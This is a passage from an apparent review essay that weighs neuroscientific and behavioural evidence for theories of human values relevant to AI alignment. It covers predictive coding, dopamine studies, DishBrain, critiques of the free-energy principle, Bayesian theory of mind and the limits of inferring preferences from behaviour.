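How good a solution has to be depends on how much error people can survive. If the margin is wide, an AI with a slightly different idea of fairness might still cooperate and accept correction, as people with different ideas of fairness usually do. If the margin is narrow, developers would have to control the training data closely, monitor the system and limit its abilities. If any mismatch is fatal, Millidge thinks alignment is hopeless, since no two humans have identical concepts. In 2023 he thought the evidence from language models pointed towards one of the more hopeful cases,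 but noted that these models were not full agents and so had less reason to seek power.

Some readers doubted that a resemblance to the brain would help much with alignment. One pointed out that a villain's brain has the same structure as anyone else's. Another didn't want an AI that resembled a human child and would rather use a model of a child to help a very different AI understand people. Millidge largely agreed, saying that humans are not aligned enough for his taste.

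### Values under competition

The anatomy explains how Ruth gets her values from her culture, but not why her culture values honesty. Millidge addressed this question in a talk in San Diego in December 2025. He argued that competition produced human values, because groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who don't. Many people who worry about a world with many competing AIs instead expect competition to destroy everything except the pursuit of power.

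Millidge thinks evolution gave humans and many other animals drives that support cooperation. Affection helps them form alliances, and anger makes them punish cheats. Human societies then turned these drives into abstract values, such as duty and justice, that they could teach to children. The talk gives innate social drives a larger role than the 2023 account did, which brings Millidge closer to the position of Kulveit, who helped organise the event.

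Millidge lists six conditions that values of this kind need. No agent can be far more powerful than the rest, and cooperation has to leave everyone better off. Cheating must be possible, or there would be no need for values that prevent it. Agents must also remember how others behaved, be able to communicate, and have limited computing power.

A simple game shows why memory matters. Two traders earn 3 each from an honest deal. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns 5, and if both cheat they earn 1 each. After each deal there is a probability p that they will meet again, and a trader who has been cheated never trusts the other again. Over the whole relationship,

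honest trading earns 3/(1 − p)

cheating from the start earns 5 + p/(1 − p)

If p is 0.9, honesty earns 30 and cheating 14. If p is 0.2, honesty earns 3.75 and cheating 5.25. Honesty earns more than cheating whenever p is above one half. If the traders forgot each other after every deal, cheating would earn more at any value of p.

Some of the conditions might hold even better for AIs than for people, because AIs might have longer memories and be able to inspect each other's internal states. But other conditions could fail if one AI became much more powerful than all the others, or if AIs could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them. Millidge regards a rule such as "do not steal" as a shortcut for creatures who can't do that calculation, and an AI that could do it would not need the rule. He also suggests that AIs might merge into enormous shared minds, though he says this part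 is speculative.

One commentator accepted that evolution and game theory explain many human drives, but worried that calling whatever emerges among AIs "human values" was a sleight of hand. People who fear losing human values are not usually worried that machines will break their contracts with each other. AIs could deal honestly with each other and still have no interest in humans, who might have little to trade and no power to punish anyone. Millidge's own condition about power suggests the same worry. He proposed aligning as many AIs as possible, so that they could band together against the others, and connecting human brains more directly to the AIs' society, but said he had no good answers.

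## Brain experiments: how well the theories are supported

The theories of value described so far depend on claims about the brain that neuroscientists can test. Worley's and Kulveit's theories assume that prediction errors guide behaviour well beyond the senses. Millidge's assumes that the cortex learns by predicting, that the dopamine system trains behaviour, and that the brain's concepts resemble those in language models. Neuroscientists have evidence on all these claims, but nearly all of it comes from experiments with sights, sounds, fruit juice and ordinary speech.

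### Prediction errors in the cortex

In 2012 Georg Keller and two colleagues had mice run on a ball while a virtual corridor moved past them at the speed they ran. When the researchers occasionally froze the corridor for a moment, some neurons in the primary visual cortex fired strongly. A still picture alone is not a strong stimulus, so the response seems to depend on what the mouse's brain expected to see as it ran.

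Other apparent prediction errors have a simpler explanation. If someone hears the same tone three times and then a different one (xxxY), the last tone produces a larger response. The brain may have predicted another x. But neurons that respond to x respond less as it repeats, while those that respond to Y have not been weakened in this way, and this alone would make the response to Y larger.

Researchers separate the two explanations by playing xxxY repeatedly until the listener expects the final Y, and then playing xxxX. The last tone repeats the one before it, so tired neurons should respond weakly. But it also breaks the pattern, so a brain that predicts whole sequences should produce an error. Neuroscientists call a tone that differs from those just before it a local oddball, and a sequence that breaks the learned pattern a global oddball.

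Responses to global oddballs fit predictive coding less well. Westerberg and colleagues recorded the firing of neurons in the visual cortex during both local and global oddballs. In *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, Nejat, Maier and colleagues (2026) say the results diverge from several predictive-coding hypotheses, above all for global oddballs. One summary of the recordings mentions a response to local oddballs that progresses up the visual hierarchy, as predictive coding requires, but no such order in time for global ones. In 2021, Solomon and colleagues had already reported limited evidence for sensory prediction errors in the visual cortex of macaques and humans.

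These experiments all concern perception. A mouse's visual neurons would presumably respond to the frozen corridor whether or not the mouse wanted to reach the end. Worley's theory also depends on the claim that a rise in prediction error feels bad and a fall feels good, which none of the experiments tested.

### Scoring the literature

Nejat and colleagues tried to measure how well published work supports predictive coding as a whole. They wrote a glossary of 36 factors, grouped them into three hypotheses, and had ten language models score 31 papers on each factor from −1 (the paper contradicts it) to 1 (the paper supports it). The table's last column adds the reported change to the local score.

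| Hypothesis | Score for local oddballs | Change for global oddballs | Score for global oddballs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions suppress the response to expected input | 0.46 | −0.05 | 0.41 |
| Errors pass forward up the cortical hierarchy | 0.51 | −0.16 | 0.35 |
| The mechanism is the same across brain areas, senses and species | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.28 |

Support is weakest for the last hypothesis, ubiquity, and may be even weaker than the table suggests. Nejat and colleagues also report an average ubiquity score of 0.23 across both kinds of oddball, which is lower than either score in the ubiquity row. The papers disagree more about global oddballs than about local ones. Even without Westerberg and colleagues' paper, the clear outlier, one measure of the spread in their scores was about three times as large for global oddballs.

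The scores reflect how much the papers seem to agree with the hypotheses, not how likely the hypotheses are to be true. The 31 papers include theoretical proposals as well as experiments, and a paper that proposes a hypothesis will seem to agree with it. Three of the papers closest to the rest were theoretical, one each by Friston, Spratling, and Bastos, who also co-wrote the scoring study. The ten models gave fairly similar scores, which is a reason to trust their reading of what each paper claims, but they could not check whether the claims were correct.

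Theories of value depend most on how widespread the proposed mechanism is in the brain. Worley and Kulveit extend a mechanism that neuroscientists proposed for vision to hunger, status and love for one's family. If the mechanism is hard to find across the cortex even for simple sequences of sounds and pictures, evidence for it in some visual areas gives little reason to expect it to govern motivation.

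### Dopamine and the training of behaviour

The evidence that dopamine carries reward prediction errors is much stronger. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that were given drops of fruit juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

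These responses match the difference between received and expected reward. If a drop of juice is worth 1, then when the juice is due

error for unexpected juice = 1 − 0 = 1

error for expected juice = 1 − 1 = 0

error for missing juice = 0 − 1 = −1

In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested in rats whether the dopamine signal causes learning, which recordings could not show. A rat normally learns little about a new cue if another cue already predicts the reward, because the reward is expected. When the researchers activated dopamine neurons as the reward arrived, the rats learned about the new cue anyway.

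The dopamine signal may not be purely about reward. In 2017 Yuji Takahashi and colleagues gave rats chocolate or vanilla milk, which the rats liked about equally, and switched the flavor without warning. Dopamine neurons responded to the switch even though the value of the drink had not changed. This is difficult to reconcile with keeping sensory and reward prediction errors entirely separate, as Millidge and Byrnes mostly do.

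Dopamine experiments are relevant to how values form, because both men think that reward strengthens the thoughts and habits that lead to it. Nobody disputes why juice is rewarding, but Millidge's claim that honesty can be rewarding in itself is harder to test. A burst of dopamine after someone tells the truth would not be enough to confirm it, since the burst might come from relief or the prospect of praise.

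### Neurons that track the value of options

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad came closer to measuring a preference in the brain. They offered monkeys choices between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey chose one drop of juice A as often as three drops of juice B, then a drop of A was worth three drops of B to that monkey. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, fired in proportion to this value, regardless of where the options appeared on the screen or which way the monkey had to move its eyes to choose.

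A neuron that tracks the value of the chosen juice would therefore fire about equally for one drop of A and three drops of B. This suggests that the brain can compare different goods, or at least different juices, on one scale. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv disputed this interpretation in 2021, arguing that the brain may be able to choose without computing such values.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad inferred what each juice was worth to the monkey from its choices, then looked for neurons whose activity matched. Even if their findings are right, the same method applied to a smoker who would quit if he knew the facts would probably find neurons that track how much he wants the cigarette now. To find a signal for what he would endorse on reflection, a scientist would need another way to establish what that is.

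### Language areas and language models

Millidge's comparison between the brain's language areas and language models has experimental support. In these experiments, researchers record a person's brain activity as they listen to speech, and give the same words to a language model. For each word, the model produces a long list of internal numbers. The researchers fit a formula that predicts brain activity from those numbers, then test it on words that weren't used to fit it.

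In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models predicted brain activity. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better. In some datasets, the best model accounted for nearly all the variation that any model could have explained, given the noise in the recordings. In *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026), Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues mention a more recent model that accurately predicts activity across the language areas during everyday conversation.

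Ordinary factors might make the match look closer than it is. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues found in 2024 that a sentence's length and its position in the passage explained much of the match in a widely used dataset. Senden and colleagues add that the architecture of the conversation model does not reflect biology. They also write that it is hard to tell whether such a network succeeds because it works like a brain or because of how engineers built it.

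This evidence bears on the claim Millidge considered easiest, that an AI trained on text will acquire concepts close to human ones. The evidence is about understanding, not motivation. For example, a swindler and his victim both know what "honest" means, and a language model might predict activity in the language areas of their brains equally well.

### Neurons that play Pong

Most of these experiments test predictive coding or reinforcement learning. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to test active inference. The researchers, who included Friston, grew a layer of mouse or human neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected it to a simplified version of the video game Pong. They called the system DishBrain.

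Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position: the choice of electrode showed how high the ball was, and the pulse rate showed how far away it was. Other electrodes recorded activity in "motor" regions, where more firing in one moved the paddle up and more in another moved it down. When the paddle hit the ball, the neurons received a brief burst of identical pulses on all eight electrodes. When it missed, they received four seconds of random stimulation, and the ball started again in a random direction.

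Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to reduce surprise, they should come to avoid whatever leads to random stimulation. In this game, they would do so by hitting the ball. The experiment used no food or other conventional reward.

They analysed 399 sessions and compared the first five minutes of each with the remaining fifteen. Only the living cultures that received information about the ball improved, and in the later period they outperformed every control group, including chips without cells and a paddle that moved at random. The improvement is statistically clear. The t values are 6.15 over 101 sessions for mouse neurons and 10.44 over 138 sessions for human neurons. If these come from paired comparisons, the standardised size of the improvement is

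mouse neurons: 6.15/√101 ≈ 0.6

human neurons: 10.44/√138 ≈ 0.9

These effects are medium to large by the usual conventions, but they measure improvement relative to its variation between sessions, not how well the cultures played. One reader estimated from the plots that even the practised cultures hit the ball only about once per rally. The human neurons also began worse than the controls, so part of their gain was a recovery from a bad start. The sessions came from only nine mouse and eleven human cultures, which makes the calculation above too generous. Kagan and colleagues also acknowledge that the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session.

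### What the neurons were avoiding

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss. One group of cultures received the original feedback, and a second received silence before the ball restarted. For a third, the ball bounced and play continued without feedback. Only the cultures with the original feedback improved significantly over time. The silence group did better than the no-feedback group, which Kagan and colleagues attribute to the unpredictable restart.

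This shows that feedback matters, but not that unpredictability makes it work. The random stimulation after a miss also lasted forty times as long as the pulses after a hit, and a later description of the system gives its voltage as twice as high, so the neurons could have been avoiding a long, strong disturbance. Kagan and colleagues themselves say that regular pulses might stabilise the connections between neurons and random ones disrupt them, which could be described without active inference. A better comparison would follow a miss with stimulation of the same length and strength as the random kind, but identical every time. If the cultures learn by reducing surprise, they should learn much less from this than from random stimulation.

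One result fits the theory poorly. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the neurons' activity, which is higher when the activity is more varied, as a rough measure of surprise. Random stimulation raised entropy, as they had predicted, but silence raised it more, even though the cultures learned less from silence. They suggest that entropy may be too simple a measure because an active-inference agent also considers the surprise it expects from its actions. They call the results supportive but not conclusive.

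*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared the cultures with three reinforcement-learning programs. The cultures did better when the programs had 70 rallies to learn from, about as many as a culture plays in twenty minutes. After tens of thousands of rallies, all three programs overtook the cultures. The study comes from largely the same group, so it isn't an independent replication. Fast learning could also have several causes besides active inference.

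The public dispute was mostly about wording. Thirty researchers, among them Padoa-Schioppa, signed a letter by Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*. They objected to the word "sentience" and accused the team of overselling its work. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used the word in a technical sense, defined in the original paper as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They conceded that their introduction had left out earlier work the critics identified. Kagan also told Scientific American that the neurons show no signs of consciousness. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

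The most important fact about DishBrain for human values is that the experimenters chose the goal, by delivering random stimulation after misses. If they had delivered it after hits instead, the theory predicts that the neurons would have learned to miss.

### Can the theories be tested?

If a theory can accommodate any result, experiments give it little support. In *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience* (2012), the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that Bayesian models of the mind have this problem. A modeller chooses the prior, the likelihood and how heavily to penalise different errors, often after seeing the data, and with enough freedom in these choices can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

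A familiar illusion shows how this can happen. Someone lifts a large box and a small box that both weigh 1 kg. Suppose she expects 2 kg from the large one and 0.5 kg from the small one, and gives her expectation and her senses equal weight. She should then feel

large box: (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 kg

small box: (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 kg

In fact people feel that the small box is heavier. Modellers have since reproduced the illusion by adding prior beliefs about how dense small and large objects are. This explanation might be right, but if modellers add a new prior whenever a model fails, the repair counts in the model's favour only once the model also predicts something else, such as how the illusion will change after people have handled unusually dense objects.

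Piotr Litwin and Marcin Miłkowski criticized predictive processing on related grounds in 2020, calling it "unification by fiat". Researchers describe perception, movement and mental illness in the same vocabulary, but their models can differ considerably, so evidence for one may lend little support to the others. For instance, the response of neurons to the frozen corridor is not evidence that a man who wants to sleep eight hours has a fixed prediction that he will.

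The philosopher Daniel Williams argues that the free-energy principle seems important because its proponents equivocate between two claims. The first, that organisms minimise free energy, only redescribes the fact that they stay alive. It is plausibly true of every organism but has no important implications for how brains work. The second is that organisms stay alive by means of a brain mechanism that minimises free energy. This would be important if true, but it isn't true by definition and needs its own evidence. Williams thinks proponents treat the second claim as if it were as certain as the first.

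In 2025 the movement scientist Madhur Mangalam extended such doubts to the whole research programme in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*. He argues that the programme's models are too flexible to refute, and that researchers mistake a mathematical description of behaviour for the mechanism that produces it. His criticism goes further than the evidence requires. Westerberg and colleagues tested specific predictions about which neurons should respond and in what order, and the predictions did badly. This shows that predictive coding in the cortex is testable, though it is much harder to say what recording would count against the wider theories.

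### Byrnes's objections and Leventov's reply

Byrnes takes a similar position in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He accepts that the cortex makes explicit predictions, learns from its errors, and interprets its input by something like probabilistic inference, but he objects to the free-energy principle as a theory of the whole brain. Roman Leventov answered him point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023).

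Byrnes notes that the free-energy principle is a tautology, as its proponents admit. Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conservation laws in physics, is also a tautology, but physicists who try to avoid it soon find themselves proving it again. Byrnes had yet to see a specific claim about the brain's algorithms that was easier to explain with the free-energy principle than without it. Leventov offered DishBrain as an example, though he later said he had only skimmed the paper. DishBrain is a weak example as long as ordinary changes in the connections between neurons could also explain its improvement.

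Byrnes also argues that a principle that applies equally to bacteria and people is a strange starting point for explaining curiosity or self-reflection. Leventov replies that generality is the purpose of the principle. He argues that alignment researchers need concepts that apply to any agent because nobody knows what the first very capable AIs will look like inside.

Byrnes uses a thermostat example to show how unhelpful active inference can be. Two thermostats, both set to 20 degrees, control one heater, which comes on only if both call for heat. One is in a room at 17 degrees and the other in a room at 22. It is easy to see that the heater stays off if you think of the thermostats as switches, but much harder to work out if you think of the system as "predicting" 20 degrees. Leventov accepts that control theory is useful for engineered machines, but thinks it gives an incomplete picture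 of brains and neural networks, which grow or learn their structure.

Byrnes and Leventov disagree in the same way about a lizard that moves between warm and cool spots. Byrnes would describe it as a reinforcement learner that finds warmth rewarding when it is cold. Leventov sees no reason to make that the default description, because scientists still have to test which algorithm better predicts the lizard's behaviour. He prefers active inference because it includes a form of reinforcement learning as a special case. But where the two theories make the same predictions, watching the lizard can't show which is correct.

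Byrnes also complains that the literature confuses two meanings of "prediction". A weather computer produces a signal now that is meant to approximate a later one, whereas a thermostat only acts as if it expected 20 degrees. Leventov says that Byrnes never defines the difference, although the description of the weather computer is close to a definition. But Leventov concedes that much of the literature hides the gap between the free-energy principle, which concerns beliefs about the present, and active inference, which adds beliefs about the future. He treats active inference as inspired by the principle and not derived from it, so the principle need not explain where goals come from. Williams takes a similar view. Byrnes also objects that the theory's proponents sometimes confuse evolution with learning during a lifetime, and Leventov grants that good work on evolution within the theory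 had only just begun to appear.

The most important objection for values concerns learning. When a woman throws a dart and it lands to the left, she sees where it went, so her brain can correct its prediction of where such a throw will land. But she can't see which arm movement would have hit the bullseye, so she has to try different throws. Byrnes concludes that correcting predictions and acting to make them come true require at least partly different algorithms. Leventov agrees that brains nearly always implement the two separately, but says that perception exists to guide action, so scientists should also study how they work together.

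On this point they mostly disagree about emphasis. But if the brain selects actions by a separate algorithm, a complete account of prediction in the cortex could leave out most of what determines a person's goals. Leventov calls the current form of active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency, because most minds cannot combine all their beliefs into one consistent set. He still expects it to stay useful, as Newtonian mechanics has.

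### Descriptions and mechanisms

Thomas Griffiths and colleagues gave a more modest defence of Bayesian models in their 2012 reply to Bowers and Davis. They argued that such models describe the problem a mind has to solve and what a good solution would look like, but leave open how neurons reach it. Similarly, a map of the quickest routes through a city can predict where taxi drivers will go without describing how the drivers think. On this view, experiments can refute a particular model but not the general framework.

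Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, examined whether researchers treat Bayesian models as useful tools or as descriptions of real mechanisms. They used three language models to rate 6,858 passages from 210 articles on a scale from 0 (purely a useful tool) to 100 (a real mechanism). Most of the literature was rated "weakly realist". The label is misleading, because that band runs from 11 to 27 and includes passages that simply describe or apply a model. Most passages therefore make only a weak claim about mechanisms.

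Few researchers are consistent about this. Only 1.4 per cent of articles stayed within one of the seven bands, and 59.5 per cent ranged over four or more. Articles on perception and movement scored 8.8 points higher than articles on higher cognition, so researchers make their strongest claims about mechanisms in the areas furthest from values. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the three models often scored hedged passages differently, and a single expert supplied the ratings used to check their scores.

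The modest defence protects Bayesian models from much of the criticism, but it makes them less useful for grounding values in the brain. If "she has a prior preference for honesty" only summarises how a woman chooses, her brain may contain nothing that corresponds to the preference, so Worley may have nothing to read from her neurons.

### Inferring the brain's loss functions

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault and colleagues suggest a different use for neural recordings, which is to infer the brain's loss functions. A loss function is the number that a learning system is trained to reduce, such as its average error in predicting the next word. They hope that AI systems could then be trained on objectives more like those that shape people. One method is to train artificial networks on several candidate loss functions and see which network most closely resembles the brain.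 The proposal doesn't require the free-energy principle, since the candidates can include prediction, reward or any mixture of the two.

A good match would not be enough to identify the loss function, because a network's structure also affects what it does. Senden and colleagues describe a simulation of 30 areas of the macaque cortex that could hold information in working memory without being trained on any task. A researcher who found the same ability in a brain recording might wrongly infer that the brain has a loss function for memory. Researchers would therefore need detailed maps of the connections between brain areas to hold the structure fixed while they varied the loss.

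They would also need recordings that cover the hypothalamus and brainstem together with the cortex and the dopamine system. Much of the evidence above comes from the cortex, but if Byrnes is right, the innate drives are mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The recordings would have to continue while an animal learns, because changes in its brain are evidence of the loss function. Some should come from animals that are hungry, frightened or caring for their young, because an animal in a quiet laboratory may give little sign of what its drives are.

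Human values add a further difficulty. Suppose one network learns to be honest and another learns to win approval. As long as honesty brings praise, both will tell the truth, and their internal activity may look much the same. To tell which network a woman's brain resembles, researchers would have to record from her when honesty would put her at a disadvantage and nobody would find out if she lied. They would also have to change the signals they think are responsible and see whether her choices change. Experimenters can change such signals in rats, but in people they can record from single neurons only in the few patients who have electrodes implanted for medical reasons.

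## Behavioural experiments: inferring what people want from what they do

Researchers can rarely record from electrodes inside people's brains, so most evidence about what people want comes from watching what they do. People routinely infer each other's desires this way. Psychologists have studied how they do it, and some alignment researchers hope to build AIs that can do the same.

### Planning in reverse

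Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe a woman who is walking down a street, stops suddenly and runs back the other way. An onlooker might think that she has changed her mind about where to go, or that she has remembered an errand. They propose that the onlooker has a rough model of how a sensible person turns beliefs and goals into actions, and works backwards through it from the actions to the goal. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others "theory of mind", and this account of it is known as Bayesian theory of mind because it uses Bayes' rule:

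p(goal | actions) ∝ p(actions | goal) × p(goal)

The model assumes that each step lowers a route's value, so a sensible person usually takes a short route. Because people sometimes take a longer one, the model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value). The higher β is, the more reliably a person chooses the best action.

Suppose that a man can walk around a wall or through a gap in it. Going around costs him 10 if he is heading for the café and 12 if he is heading for the library. Going through the gap costs 12 for the café and 10 for the library. He goes around. If β is 1,

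p(around | café) = exp(−10)/(exp(−10) + exp(−12)) = 0.88

p(around | library) = exp(−12)/(exp(−10) + exp(−12)) = 0.12

If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that he wants the café is now 0.88. If β is 0.5, that probability is only 0.73, because a less reliable walker might have taken the longer route to the library.

Baker and colleagues tested this theory with animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told participants that the dot was an intelligent alien. In one experiment, 16 people saw part of a path and rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked goals. Another 16 saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third experiment, 23 people watched an alien make several trips and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between people's average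 judgements and the predictions of four models, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the model assumes about the alien | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may stop somewhere on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Its goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

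No single model did best in all three experiments, so people seem to use different ideas of a goal for different tasks. The last model in the table, a simple rule of thumb that ignores most of the path, did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment. It failed mainly when an alien had gone around a wall with a gap in it. The alien's latest steps fitted two goals equally well, but people rated one goal nearly twice as likely because an alien heading for the other would have used the gap.

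### A lunch truck that isn't there

In these mazes the alien could see everything, so its beliefs were always true. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) proposed a model that infers beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a model of this kind using a scenario in which a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch.

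A student can see a Korean food truck. A second parking spot, hidden behind a building, may hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. From his path, most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck might be there, even though that truck never appears.

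Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from his movement, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

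Leaving out false beliefs also made the model worse at predicting judgements about desires. In a second experiment, participants knew which food the student preferred but couldn't see the carts, and had to work out from his path where each cart was. The full model's correlation with their answers was again 0.91, compared with 0.63 or less for the other models.

The model's fit to the desire ratings is less impressive than it looks, because the scenarios fall into seven basic types and the model's predictions for individual scenarios added almost no information about the ratings beyond what the type provided. Baker and colleagues also left out five of their original 78 scenarios because the student's behaviour in them didn't fit any rational explanation, but an AI learning human values can't leave such cases out.

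The student is a triangle on a screen and has no real food preference, so the experiments measure how closely the model matches human observers. They don't test whether those observers would be right about a real student. An AI built on the model would judge people roughly as they judge each other, including making similar mistakes. Richardson, Baker and colleagues showed a short film to children aged three to six, and the results suggest that young children also spontaneously infer desires or preferences from what they see.

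### What Ben wants

Real people often make mistakes that an observer can't see. Ben, the shopper in de Font-Reaulx's example, takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. Suppose that an AI had thought he wanted anchovies with a probability of 0.3 and tuna with a probability of 0.7, and that it expects him to identify the contents of a can correctly with a probability of 0.8. He would take the anchovies with a probability of 0.8 if he wanted them, and 0.2 if he wanted tuna. So

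p(wants anchovies | takes anchovies) = (0.3 × 0.8)/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

The answer depends heavily on how accurate the AI thinks Ben is:

| Probability that Ben identifies a can correctly | Probability that he wants anchovies |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 |

If Ben's accuracy is below 0.7, the AI should conclude that he probably wants tuna, even though he is holding anchovies.

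If Ben's mistakes are independent of each other, seeing him buy a second can of anchovies raises the probability from 0.63 to 0.87. But if there is instead a 20 per cent chance that he has permanently mixed up the two labels, any mistake would recur every week, and a hundred cans would leave the probability at 0.63. The AI would learn more from watching his reaction when he opens a can at home.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

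A grimace over the open can helps only if the AI assumes that people grimace when they are disappointed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how much an observer could learn without any assumptions of this kind. They make the observer's task as easy as possible by supposing that it already knows what a person would do in every situation, which they call the person's policy. The observer only has to divide the policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases:

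policy = planner(reward function)

This is like trying to find two numbers when you know only that they multiply to 12. They could be 3 and 4, or 1 and 12, or −3 and −4. Similarly, many combinations of reward and planner fit a woman who drinks four cups of coffee a day:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Being alert at work and sleeping well | Sensibly, except that she underestimates what coffee does to her sleep |
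| Nothing | She does the same things whatever the rewards are |
| Doing exactly what she does | She always takes the most rewarding action |
| Avoiding exactly what she does | She always takes the least rewarding action |
| Being drowsy at work and sleeping badly | She chooses as in the first row, but as if every reward had the opposite sign |

Watching her in new situations won't help, because each explanation can fit everything she would ever do. When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

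Suppose that the shortest program for the woman's policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and that applying a planner to a reward function takes another 50 bits of code. No explanation can be shorter than 999,950 bits, because adding those 50 bits to it would give a shorter program for her policy. But adding perhaps 100 bits to the policy's program is enough to write the explanation "she values doing exactly this". That absurd explanation is therefore within 150 bits of the shortest possible one.

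The sensible explanation in the first row is probably longer, since it has to include the strength of each of her biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would need many details like this. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so whoever wrote the account would have to take sides. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The formal results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

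The last row of the table doesn't depend on the conjecture, because adding two minus signs to the first row produces it. The two explanations are therefore about equally simple, even if the sensible one turns out to be the simplest of all. An AI that chose the last row would try to keep the woman drowsy and awake at night. The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation also leaves choices unchanged, but it applies to people whose preferences are consistent, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann allow for any kind of irrationality.

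A brain scan probably wouldn't solve the problem. A recording that showed reward prediction errors might count against the second row, because a brain that ignored rewards would have little use for such signals. It's harder to see how a recording could rule out the last row. A scientist who found neurons that fire more when the coffee arrives would still have to decide whether they signal something the woman wants or something she perversely seeks out. If Kulveit is right that beliefs and motivations are almost impossible to separate, her brain may not contain a separate planner and reward function.

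People nevertheless judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and are not learned from observation. One example might be that people usually regret mistakes and not successes. Baker and colleagues' models rely on another, that a sensible walker avoids unnecessary steps. The result therefore does not rule out value learning, but a designer has to supply such assumptions.

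### Alice, Beth and the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already tried building in some assumptions about how people go wrong. Their model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people give too much weight to whatever is about to happen:

present value = reward/(1 + k × delay)

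If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 today is worth 100, and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44. Someone who discounts this way plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when day 30 comes.

In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. To see how this could happen, suppose doughnuts are worth 6 to her when she arrives and −4 one step later, when she feels unwell. The café is worth 1 on arrival and 4 one step later. The doughnut shop is three steps from her starting point and the café is five.

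| | Value at the start | Value at the doughnut shop's door |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnuts | 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70 | 6 − 4/2 = 4.00 |
| Café | 1/6 + 4/7 = 0.74 | 1/3 + 4/4 = 1.33 |

Without discounting, the café is worth 5 in total and the doughnuts only 2. Alice sets out for the café because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind when she reaches the doughnut shop. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Under a model that assumes good planning with occasional random errors, both paths could only be explained as unlikely errors.

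Evans and colleagues' program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error, and calculates how well each explains a path. The researchers compared its conclusions with human judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 participants learned that the person on the map knew the area and had gone to the café twice before. The participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

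In the second experiment, people were given neither piece of background information and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for a path like Alice's and 40 for one like Beth's. They mentioned temptation less often than ordinary preferences or false beliefs. An example of a false belief is that someone on Beth's route might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The program and the participants agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation for each path.

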